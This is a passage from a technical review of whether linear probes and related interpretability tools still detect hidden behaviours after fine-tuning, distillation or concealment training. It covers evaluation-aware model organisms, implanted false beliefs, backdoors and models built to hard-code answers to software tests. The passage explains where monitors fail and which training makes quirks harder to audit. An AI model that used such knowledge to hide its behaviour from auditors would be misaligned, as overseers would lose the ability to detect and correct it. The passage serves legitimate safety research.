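| Shift by (3, 0) | 0.983 | 53% | 0.983 |
| Shift by (0, 3) | 0.983 | 93% | 0.983 |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.967 | 90% | 0.983 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.856 | 77% | 0.983 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.500 | 50% | 0.983 |

An auditor can correct a uniform shift without labels by running the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and moving the cutoff by the average change in score. This correction is only approximate if fine-tuning moves harmful and harmless prompts by different amounts. Correcting a rotation requires labelled examples from the fine-tuned model.

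The angle alone can also be misleading. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the harmless prompts where they were and moves the mean of the harmful ones from (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 1.73). The line between the means turns by 30°, but the frozen probe's scores don't change because it doesn't use the second coordinate. A refitted probe would do better, reaching 0.993.

These examples assume that the fine-tuning did not involve the probe. Training a model against a fixed probe can make that probe unreliable, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports.

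### Harmful requests before and after distillation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both kinds of failure in real models. He fitted a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, which have had no training as assistants, then applied each probe unchanged to two later versions of its model. One was the developer's own chat model. DeepSeek made the other by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger reasoning model.

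The probe is a logistic regression on the average activation over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Its training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain the same alarming words. One safe prompt is "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data.

| Base model | Rotation after distillation | Probe on base model | Frozen probe on distilled model | Refitted probe on distilled model |
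|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The last three columns are AUROCs, and the rotation is the angle between the two models' difference-of-means directions. Distillation turned the direction by more than 30° in every model, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.011. In the chat models, the direction turned by 17 to 34° and the AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. Refitting the probe on the distilled models would have raised the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.033.

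A small loss is still possible. The 95% intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos points out that these intervals are too narrow because the rounds of testing share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four models is better evidence than any single interval.

The rotation also had little to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. So an auditor could not conclude from a 30° rotation in a suspect model that someone had tampered with how the model represents harm.

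If activations formed round clouds, as in the two-dimensional example, the frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a refitted probe could achieve, which is 82 to 86% at these angles. The frozen probes kept 88 to 98%. A frozen probe can keep more than cos θ when the two groups move apart along a direction in which the prompts within each group also vary a lot. This increases the angle but lets a refitted probe separate the groups only slightly better. Tsatsos calls the comparison exploratory because it is based on four numbers.

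The cutoff transferred less well than the ranking. Tsatsos also tested the probes on prompts from OR-Bench, which include harmless requests that sound dangerous. At the default cutoff, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of these harmless requests on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones. But the AUROC for telling them from toxic prompts changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. The scores must have moved upwards while the order of the prompts stayed much the same. This is a milder version of the shift by (3, 0), and an auditor who checked only the AUROC would have missed it.

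A probe's cutoff can fail on a different dataset even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a cutoff to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench, so the probes are probably detecting alarming wording in part.

The study didn't vary the amount of training or measure behaviour, such as how often each model complied with harmful requests. Tsatsos also tested some models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. This result is weak evidence about the probe because the training had barely changed the models' activations. Their average cosine similarity with the base model's activations was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation.

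Neither distillation nor chat training was meant to change which requests the model represents as harmful. Training that is meant to change the property a frozen probe measures is a harder test of the probe.

### Truth probes and implanted facts

Synthetic document fine-tuning aims to make a model believe a false claim. Researchers describe a world in which the claim is true and have a language model write thousands of news articles, papers and blog posts set in that world. They then train the target model to predict this text, as in ordinary pre-training. Rowan Wang and colleagues developed a widely used version in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025).

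A model trained in this way will usually repeat the false claim, but it might do so without representing it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used linear probes to compare implanted facts with knowledge the model had acquired normally. The model often represented the two similarly, so a truth probe will tend to score the implanted claim as true. Implausible claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world were easier to dislodge, and their representations remained distinct from those of genuine knowledge.

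More training could make detection harder in this case. Suppose true statements have an average score of 1.5 on a truth probe and false ones −1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Before training, the claims to be implanted score like other false statements, so the probe separates them from true ones with an AUROC of 0.983. If training raises their average score to 0, the AUROC falls to 0.86. At 1.5, it is 0.5, and the probe no longer separates implanted beliefs from ordinary ones. Over the same period, the model may have gone from denying the claims to asserting them every time, so the probe's performance would fall as the behaviour became more frequent.

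The score could plausibly rise with the number and variety of documents. A model can predict a few similar documents by memorising their wording, but it may find it easier to treat the claim like any other fact when it has to predict thousands of documents that apply the claim in different contexts. This would be harder with a claim that conflicts with much of what the model already knows. The explanation fits the effect of plausibility, but testing it would require truth-probe scores at several document counts.

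In this example the probe is working properly, because the fine-tuned model now represents the claim as true. An auditor looking for tampering would do better to compare the claim's scores in the original and fine-tuned models, because a large rise in one claim's score would stand out when many others stayed stable. That comparison only works if the frozen probe still measures whether the fine-tuned model represents a claim as true.

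### Truth probes that drift

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They rebuilt four AuditBench organisms, whose hidden behaviours include promoting animal welfare and hard-coding the answers to software tests. They first trained the model on synthetic documents, then trained it to conceal the behaviour. The documents mention invented companies and AI systems, and they wanted to know whether training on these documents confuses the model about what exists in general.

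The researchers fitted truth probes on the original model with 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the frozen probes to statements that various things exist. Some of these things were real, such as penicillin, while others came from fiction or were invented by the researchers.

The study compares training the finished chat model directly with grafting, Nutter and colleagues' term for training an adapter on the base model and adding the resulting weight change to the chat model. Both methods use the same documents. Before training, the frozen probes separated real things from unreal ones with an AUROC of 0.84 in both Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives their average AUROCs over the four organisms after training.

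| Model and stage | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, after the documents | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, after concealment training | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after the documents | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after concealment training | 0.80 | 0.83 |

In Qwen, the first stage severely reduced the frozen probe's performance, and the second stage restored about half of what was lost. The total amount of training therefore can't determine how far a frozen probe degrades. Perhaps the return to ordinary conversations in the second stage moved the activations back towards those used to fit the probe.

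The fall to 0.65 might mean that the probe had stopped measuring truth, or that the model had become confused. There is good evidence that the model was confused. When asked to choose between completions such as "real" and "fictional", the directly trained Qwen organisms gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 1% in the original model. The average chance they gave invented things of being real rose from about 6% to 60%.

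The probe's scores, however, changed mostly for real things. Its average probability for them fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%. In the same models' answers, confidence that real things were real stayed at about 91%, so the probe's 16-point drop looks more like drift in the probe than a change of belief. Fitting a new truth probe on the trained organism, with the same 1,600 ordinary statements, would help distinguish the two.

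For Llama, the result depends heavily on the measure used. After direct training, the gap between the probe's average probabilities for real and invented things shrank from 29 to 11 points, nearly as large a loss as Qwen's drop from 30 to 10, but the AUROC barely changed. The gap can shrink because the scores have been compressed or shifted, even when most real things still rank above most unreal ones, and AUROC measures only that ranking. The two measures may also cover different items, since the gap leaves out well-known fiction.

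In these organisms, the strength of the trained behaviour was a poor guide to whether the frozen probe still worked. Nutter and colleagues report this strength on a scale from 0 to 100. After the documents, the directly trained Qwen organisms averaged 61 and the grafted ones 54, compared with 25 for the original model. Although the two behaved fairly similarly, the frozen probe's AUROCs on them were 0.65 and 0.75. In Llama, direct training produced much stronger behaviour than grafting (75 against 43), but the frozen probe did almost equally well on both.

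A separate experiment with five false claims in Qwen3-14B comes closest to comparing different amounts of training, although it measures belief from the model's answers rather than with a probe. The model's belief in the claims rose from 10 to 84 on a 100-point scale by an early checkpoint, and reached 93 by the end of training. The gap in its answers between real and invented things fell from 87 to 60 points by the early checkpoint, and ended at 67. Most of the side effects therefore appeared before the belief reached its final level, and more training didn't narrow this gap any further.

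### A model that recognises tests without saying so

Frozen probes would be especially useful for detecting evaluation awareness. Developers usually look for it in a model's written reasoning, but if a new model mentions tests less often, it may recognise them less often or just write about them less. Auditors have labels from models that do mention tests, and would like to use those labels to fit probes that work on models that don't.

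Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model to test this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judges that it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know the code, but the researchers can label every answer by its presence or absence.

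Training began with 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional model family, the X100 series, that uses the sign in this way. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 transcripts from which another model had removed any mention of tests or the sign. Finally, they applied DPO with 31,644 pairs of answers. They used only one training recipe, so the study can't show the effect of more or less training.

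The behaviour rate varied widely with the prompt. With a system prompt that identified it as an X100 model, the organism used the sign in 99.7% of answers to MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), 14.8% of ordinary chats from WildChat, and 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling it that it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while telling it that it was not under evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every benchmark. The organism mainly responds to questions that look like exam questions. It used the sign less often on prompts where the original model had voiced suspicions about the user's intentions.

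Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten linear probes on the original model, without using the sign as a label. Four are difference-of-means probes for pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a real user and one announcing an AI evaluator. They trained the other six on the original model's reasoning, which sometimes includes remarks that a question looks like a test. They also chose each probe's layer using the original model, so nothing about the probes depended on the organism.

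They compared the probes with two other methods, also built on the original model. The Jacobian Lens uses a linear approximation of the later layers to translate an activation into probabilities for words. Its score compares the weight on words like "benchmark" with the weight on words like "customer". The other is an activation oracle, like the one in *Telling FIBS*. They used all three methods to predict whether the sign would appear. The table shows AUROCs at the position where each method did best, just before the model starts to reason.

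| Test set | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian Lens score | Best activation oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary chats) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test-like cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

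Even these numbers overstate how well the methods work, because each column shows the best of 10 to 22 versions, chosen by its results on the organism. The BBH scores are especially uninformative because prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Among twelve directions unrelated to evaluation, the top 5% reached a median of 0.692 or more at the same position, higher than the best probe's 0.661.

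On WildChat, telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the behaviour rate from 14.8% to 62.1%, but the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.583. The weights were the same in both cases, so training can't explain the difference. Perhaps telling the model this raised every prompt's score, and something other than test-like wording then determined which answers got the sign.

The poor results may be due to rotation of the relevant direction, but it can't have rotated completely. The probe built from sixteen prompt pairs had a median AUROC of only 0.485, yet adding its direction to the organism's activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%. Subtracting the direction on WildChat reduced the share from 14.8% to 0.9%. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar result in backdoored models, where the defection direction influenced a behaviour that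 it failed to detect.

Six of the probes may have failed because they learned from moments when the original model was about to write that it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues then trained the organism not to write such things, which could easily have removed the signal these probes rely on while leaving the recognition in place. A probe fitted on the organism, with the sign as its label, would show whether the recognition is still linearly readable. If it were, the problem would be the frozen directions.

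### Hallucination probes after adapter fine-tuning

A refitted probe may do worse than the original did before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can also change how much information a linear probe can find. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, studied this with hallucinations, which in their experiments means wrong answers to factual questions. They fine-tuned three small models on three question sets, using LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA. They then used logistic regression on the activations to predict which answers were wrong. They appear to have refitted the probes after fine-tuning, since the best layer often differs between a model and its fine-tuned versions.

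The table gives the AUROC before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.775 → 0.728 | 0.781 → 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.856 → 0.865 | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.736 → 0.741 |

The two LoRA variants changed the scores in the same direction as LoRA in all nine cases. Detection improved on TriviaQA, got worse on NQ-Open, and had mixed results on SQuAD, where models find the answer in a passage. Several of the changes are too small to mean much, particularly because Hu and colleagues don't report how much the probes' scores vary across random seeds. SQuAD scores are also less precise because the models got fewer than 10% of the answers wrong. But LoRA lowered every NQ-Open score by at least 0.03, and the gains for Llama were nearly 0.06.

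Every model had one pass through its training data with the same adapter rank and learning rate, so the study doesn't compare different amounts of training. A change in the error rate doesn't explain why the probe improved on TriviaQA and got worse on NQ-Open, because accuracy rose on both, by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 0.4 to 3.1 on NQ-Open.

Methods that use only the model's outputs improved much more consistently. One samples several answers to the same question and checks how many agree with the main one. Its average AUROC over the three adapters rose for every model and question set, by up to 0.14. Hu and colleagues link the gains to fine-tuned models giving less varied answers, which makes disagreement between samples a clearer sign of error. Fine-tuning can therefore make errors easier to detect from the outputs even when it makes them harder to detect from the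 activations.

Fine-tuning also changes which questions the model gets wrong. If it fixes the easy errors, the remaining ones may be harder for any probe to recognise, even if the model represents its uncertainty as clearly as before. Comparing the probes only on questions the model answered the same way before and after fine-tuning would remove this effect.

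## The same behaviour installed by different training methods

The grafted and directly trained Qwen organisms behaved fairly similarly, but a frozen truth probe's AUROC fell about twice as far on the directly trained ones. The training method may therefore affect detection even when the behaviour is the same. Testing this requires bringing models to the same behaviour rate by different methods, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues did in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). At similar rates, one of their detection scores differed by a factor of 20 between training methods. They used activation oracles, steering and "lens" methods that translate activations into words, but no fitted linear probes, so the result only partly applies to probes.

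### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* made researchers doubt narrow model organisms. It starts with δ_j, the average change in middle-layer activations at token position j on ordinary web text. A tool called Patchscope inserts δ_j into the model at the end of a prompt that repeats words in pairs. The model continues the pattern with the word that best matches the vector, which turns δ_j into a ranked list of words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list included "Culinary" and "masterful".

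The study tested 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six were Taboo models, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training subject, depending on the type of organism and the model. An AI agent that saw the word lists and some steered text, and could send the models five prompts, identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to activations identified it for 39%.

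The researchers explain this as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by biasing itself towards cakes at every token, whatever the text. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned activations along δ_j to their original values. Loss rose on the fine-tuning data, where the bias had been helping, and fell on ordinary web text for the Qwen and Llama models, where it had been doing harm. The web text result for Gemma was unclear. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

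On this account the trace comes from the uniformity of the data, and a model can have a strong trained behaviour without it. For example, in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied nearly the same measurement to models that give yes-or-no advice on buying cars according to a hidden rule. These models were trained on 100,000 examples and followed the rule at least 95% of the time, but on average fewer than 3% of the words were relevant. For models trained to give biased answers to medical exam questions, the average was about 1% or less. Both kinds of model had learned to give only one-word or one-letter answers, so favouring the subject at every token would probably have helped them little.

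### Diluting the training data

If uniform data cause the trace, mixing in other text should weaken it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this in three small models by adding up to 80,000 pieces of web text to a constant 40,000 false-fact documents.

| Web text per false-fact document | False-fact share of the data | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
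| 0 | 100% | Clear in all three models |
| 0.1 | 91% | Much weaker in general, gone in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1 | 50% | Agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 |
| 2 | 33% | Steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline |

A grade of 2 requires only naming the core topic. The models' belief in the false facts also weakened, severely in Llama but only slightly in Qwen and Gemma. In those two models, the trace mostly disappeared even though the number of target examples stayed the same and the behaviour barely changed.

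This differs from the backdoors in *SilentCall*, where the amount of clean data hardly mattered. A trace on unrelated text seems to depend much more on the share of target data in the training set. Raising that share while keeping the total amount of data fixed, as OpenAI did with bad health advice, could strengthen the trace for reasons that have little to do with how well the model has learned the behaviour.

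Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened the trace, but it weakened belief in the facts too, as expected if the amount of training drives both. This result doesn't show whether a detector would follow the trace or the belief if only one of them weakened.

### Comparing a suspect with a matched reference

Averaging over unrelated text can reveal what a model was trained on, but not which prompts will trigger the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds these prompts by comparing a suspect model with a publicly available "anchor" model. The method fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on a small set of benign texts, then runs other prompts through both models and scores each prompt by how much the two models' activations still differ.

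The training set is unlikely to contain the trigger of a hidden backdoor, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its response to the trigger. Triggered prompts should therefore produce a large difference between the two. The researchers report that prompts close in meaning to the trigger do too. This matters a lot in practice because a defender who doesn't know the trigger may still test something similar. They also tried an attack designed to evade the method, but it could not hide the difference without sacrificing the behaviour.

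Matching removes much of what makes plain drift hard to interpret. If harmless fine-tuning has shifted every activation by the same vector, the anchor can learn that shift from the benign texts, so the shift no longer affects the score. The anchor also replaces the benign twin that an auditor of emergent misalignment would otherwise need. However, the method relies on the behaviour being rare, because a model that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions may show the same internal changes on the benign texts, and the anchor would then learn them.

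The score measures the size of a difference between two models and needs no labelled examples, whereas a linear probe measures one direction in a single model. A probe could still be fitted to the remaining differences. If more backdoor training strengthens the response to the trigger, it should also raise the score on triggered prompts, while the score on benign prompts stays low.

### Sixty-one models at similar behaviour rates

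Szablewski and colleagues asked whether model organisms trained in the usual ways are unrealistically easy to interpret. They trained versions of two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military.

Each quirk was installed with several training methods. Six of them further train a finished model on example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs (DPO), using either quirk data alone or quirk data mixed one-to-one with unrelated data. The seventh, "integrated" training, repeats OLMo's original DPO stage with a small part of the preference data altered or added to carry the quirk. It is meant to imitate a developer introducing a quirk by accident. Including repeats with different data and random seeds, these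 methods produced 61 models.

These models can only be compared usefully if they show the quirk about equally often. Suppose a model trained on conversations mentions submarines in 80% of military answers and a DPO model does so in 30%. If a detector does better on the first model, the reason could be the training method or the higher frequency of the behaviour. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of data for each method until the rates were similar. On 435 test prompts, nearly all the models for a given quirk had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's. The rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75 to 80% for submarines.

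The researchers adjust the dose to match the rates, so they can't also hold the dose constant. In OLMo, 960 synthetic documents, 2,688 preference pairs and 3,584 conversations gave cake-fact rates of 23%, 29% and 31%, respectively, at the same learning rate. The matching is also slightly imprecise, since retraining one of the cake models with the data in a different order lowered its rate from 30% to 23%.

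The table shows the three quantities together for the OLMo submarine models. The number of target examples excludes unrelated data. The detection score comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the average activation difference on ordinary chat data. The score is the total probability of quirk-related words among the 100 most probable words at each position, measured at the last layer.

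| Training method | Target examples | Behaviour rate | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | about 7,000 | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed data | 320 | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 368 | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed data | 1,520 | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 1,040 | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The score varies by a factor of 20, while the behaviour rate varies by less than 6 percentage points. The least readable model has the highest behaviour rate and the most target examples. It was trained with a quarter of the learning rate used for the others, and its data contained about 54 unrelated preference pairs for each pair about submarines. The original OLMo already mentions submarines in 21% of its answers to these prompts, so the training raised an existing tendency.

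Random variation is unlikely to explain such a spread. Three versions of each OLMo cake model, trained on the same data in different orders, mostly got similar detection scores. This evidence is limited, because the tools detected the cake facts poorly in general and low scores have little room to vary. Detection also depended on the training data. Scores fell when the researchers replaced the submarine examples adapted from existing datasets with entirely synthetic ones, even though behaviour rates were similar.

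No training method made the quirks easiest to detect in every case. The ranking changed between quirks, between detectors, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent result was that integrated training gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. In the oracle test, an oracle described the differences between each trained model and its original on 20 unrelated prompts, and another language model guessed the quirk from the descriptions. The guesses were right 10.8% of the time for integrated models, compared with 41.1% for trained models overall.

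Part of this gap may come from the comparison model. Integrated training starts before OLMo's DPO stage, while the other methods start after it. If the researchers compared an integrated model with its own starting point, the activation difference also includes the effects of training on hundreds of thousands of ordinary preference pairs, which would make the quirk harder to detect even if it were equally strong. The Italian food results fit this explanation, since oracles that read only the trained model's activations did about equally well on every version. The large gaps between methods appeared only when oracles read the difference between those activations and another model's.

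Access to the original model mattered even more for the logit lens. It gave no score above 0.000012 in the last layer when applied to the activations of the trained submarine models alone.

### Learning the quirk from another model

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on answers written by other models. For most of these students, the teacher was one of the models trained to have a quirk. The student started from a clean model of the other family, so OLMo teachers had Gemma students and Gemma teachers had OLMo students. This avoids subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them.

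At similar behaviour rates, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% in trained models. The rate was lowest for students of DPO teachers, at 5.6%. This is close to noise, because judges checking for a different quirk found a match up to about 6% of the time at one of the two layers tested. The rate was higher for students whose teachers had learned from conversations, at 28.9%.

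The researchers suggest that ordinary quirk data have an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the model. A student learns from answers in its teacher's normal style, so it doesn't pick up the mark. Another possible reason is that they did not select answers that contained the quirk, so it is no longer in every training example. If a teacher states a false baking fact in 30% of its answers about cakes, its student's training answers are still all about cakes, but about 70% of them don't contain the false fact.

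This result should worry anyone who tests detectors only on models trained directly on examples of bad behaviour. A developer could easily train a new model on an older model's outputs without knowing that the older model has a hidden quirk. The new model could show the quirk just as often but be much harder to audit with these tools.

### Why mixing had less effect here

One-to-one mixing had no clear effect on activation oracle scores. Of eight comparisons in OLMo, mixing lowered the score substantially in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Logit lens scores tended to be lower for mixed data, as the table shows for submarines. In the earlier study, by contrast, adding a tenth as much web text was enough to weaken the trace.

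The two studies held different things constant, which may explain some of this. The earlier study kept the number of false-fact documents fixed and let belief in the facts fall. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate roughly fixed, so they had to change the training whenever mixing weakened the quirk. For the cake facts, the DPO model with only quirk data was trained on 2,688 pairs, while the mixed one needed 13,504, half of them about cakes. The mixed model was therefore trained on 2.5 times as many cake pairs, which could have restored some of the trace that the unrelated data removed.

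The learning rate complicates another comparison. The OLMo model that learned to favour Italian food from mixed DPO data had a logit-lens score of 0.019 in the second-to-last layer, against 0.001 for the one trained only on quirk data. Mixing may not explain the higher score, because the mixed model was also trained with a learning rate ten times as high and on far fewer examples (256 instead of 2,560). Both scores are small, and some of the difference could be noise. But a few large updates may also leave a different trace from many small ones that produce the same behaviour. An experiment that varied only the learning rate, at a constant behaviour rate, would test this directly.

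The unrelated data also differed. Szablewski and colleagues used chat data for the DPO and conversation models, and later found that about 36% of it was duplicates. Repeated examples are less varied than fresh web text and might dilute the quirk less.

### AuditBench and unequal rates

AuditBench covers many more kinds of behaviour than the Lottery's three quirks. As Szablewski and colleagues describe it, AuditBench also trains versions of each model with different objectives, then applies additional adversarial training, and finds that some versions are easier to audit than others. But it did not match how often the versions showed the trained behaviour. A version could therefore be harder to audit because its training left a subtler trace or because it misbehaves less often, and the audit scores alone are not enough to tell which.

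The success of an audit also depends on how the agent uses its tools. According to Wang and colleagues, AuditBench found a gap between what its tools revealed and what the auditing agents concluded from them. Their own experiments include an example of this, in which they had trained a medical model to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. An agent that could only question the model scored 3.11 out of 5 for describing the bias. The researchers then gave the agent additional answers, which the model had written with an "honesty" direction added to its activations. In one of these answers, the model invented a lithium prescription. The agent looked for a bias towards lithium, never tested the patient's age, and scored 1.00.

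An audit score can therefore fall while the activations stay the same. A linear probe avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, although someone still has to choose the probe's training data and cutoff.

### What carries over to linear probes

Of the methods in the Lottery, the logit lens is the most similar to a linear probe. For each word in the vocabulary, it multiplies the normalised activation difference by that word's output weights. It therefore amounts to a large set of linear readouts whose directions come from the model's output layer, not from labelled examples. Self-report used the output weights for "No" and "Yes" to detect lies.

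The twentyfold spread shows that models with nearly the same behaviour rate can differ greatly along fixed directions. A probe fitted on a model trained from conversations might transfer poorly to a model that learned the same quirk through integrated training. Comparing doses across training methods is risky for the same reason. If one study uses a small dose of DPO and another uses a large dose of SFT, the difference in detection could come from the method alone.

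It is much less clear that a refitted probe would do worse on integrated models. The Lottery's detectors all look for changes on prompts that are mostly unrelated to the quirk, whereas a probe for predicting the quirk would compare prompts that trigger it with prompts that don't. Integrated models mention submarines as often as the other models do, so one might have almost no general lean towards submarines and still respond just as strongly to a question about war. Its trace on unrelated text would then be weak, but a probe fitted to its responses would still work well.

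A probe can also use directions that don't correspond to any word. In Parekh's backdoored models, a direction fitted to labels still separated triggered inputs perfectly at a dose where an unsupervised method was close to chance. The logit lens could similarly miss a quirk that labelled examples would reveal. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models and training data, so this could be tested without training new model organisms. The hard part would be choosing labels, because a probe for "the prompt is about the military" would probably do well on the original OLMo too, and its accuracy would not be evidence of the quirk.

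It would be better to use only military prompts and label them by whether the model goes on to mention submarines. The submarine models do so in about three quarters of cases, so there would be examples of both outcomes. The original model could serve as a control. The probe might still reach only a moderate AUROC if much of the variation comes from random sampling of the answer. But the highest achievable AUROC would be similar for models with similar rates of mentioning submarines and similar variation between prompts, so comparing training methods would still be useful.

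### Damaged models can be harder to read

The Lottery aimed to provide a harder test by using more realistic organisms, and integrated training and distillation did mostly lower detection scores. Wang and colleagues found that realism can also make detection easier. They measured how much training had damaged each organism's general abilities, using a knowledge test (MMLU), ratings of its chat answers (MT-Bench), and how easily a judge could tell its written reasoning from the original model's.

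They reran two of the Lottery's audits on 19 of its OLMo models. Logit-lens scores, which measure how easily a model's quirk can be read, were higher for models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and for models that had kept more of their chat ability (0.61).

The sample is small, with only nineteen models and three different quirks. The submarine models had by far the highest logit-lens scores and, except with integrated training, had also received fewer examples than cake models trained by the same method. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect differences between the quirks.

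The car-buying models allow a cleaner test because each SFT model has a DPO counterpart with the same hidden rule. Wang and colleagues took 80 SFT models trained by other researchers and retrained each with DPO. Both versions followed the rule at least 95% of the time. The SFT models' chat score had fallen to 86% of the base model's, and retraining recovered much of this loss.

An AI agent then tried to work out each rule from ten of the model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool. With the logit lens, the agent's accuracy improved most for the models whose knowledge and chat scores had recovered most. After allowing for how complicated the rule was, changes in the four measures of damage and naturalness explained 25% of the variation in this improvement. Only one of the other eight methods showed a relation that seemed reliable, and that relation depended on a few models.

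Perhaps heavy training disturbs the connection between middle-layer activations and the output words, so the logit lens no longer translates the activations properly. A refitted linear probe wouldn't need that connection, but it could still lose information if training damaged the model's representation of the inputs, as happened in BERT after long fine-tuning.

Across the 163 medical models, each with one of three biases, damage had no consistent relationship with readability. Among models with the race bias, which made them choose low doses for Asian patients, those with better medical accuracy had more readable activations (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender and age biases, better chat scores went with less readable activations (−0.40 and −0.49). These correlations used the Jacobian lens. All the results are correlational, and the models also differed in training method,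 learning rate and number of passes.

More training can both strengthen the behaviour's internal signal and damage the rest of the model, and a detection score reflects both effects. Reporting MMLU and chat scores for each amount of training would show when the damage becomes large enough to matter. Damage can also make ordinary testing easier, because a model that repeats itself or can't explain its answers already looks suspicious.

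### A dose set after training

Wang and colleagues also used a method that can reduce the dose without any further training. They merge the trained model with the original by averaging their weights,

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

where W₀ is the original model and W₁ is the trained one. At q = 0 the result is the original, and at q = 1 it is the fully trained model. With a LoRA adapter, merging is the same as multiplying the adapter's scale α by q. It therefore varies one of the quantities that count as training dose while keeping the data, the random seed and the direction of the weight change fixed.

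In one model with the age bias, the behaviour rate stayed between 0.72 and 0.76 as the merge ratio q fell from 1 to 0.8. At q = 0.6 and below, it dropped under the researchers' minimum of 0.60. Medical accuracy rose from 82% of the original model's at q = 1 to 97% at the lower ratios, and the written reasoning became indistinguishable from the original's. The test used 50 prompts, so a rate of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.06, and a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.

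The plateau did not appear in every case. For the race bias, 14 of the 18 DPO models met the requirements on behaviour, but only 24 of the 90 merged models made from those 18, with q between 0.5 and 0.9, did. For the gender bias, 12 of 18 DPO models and 21 of 90 merged models met them. Merging often weakened the behaviour too much for the result to count as a working model organism.

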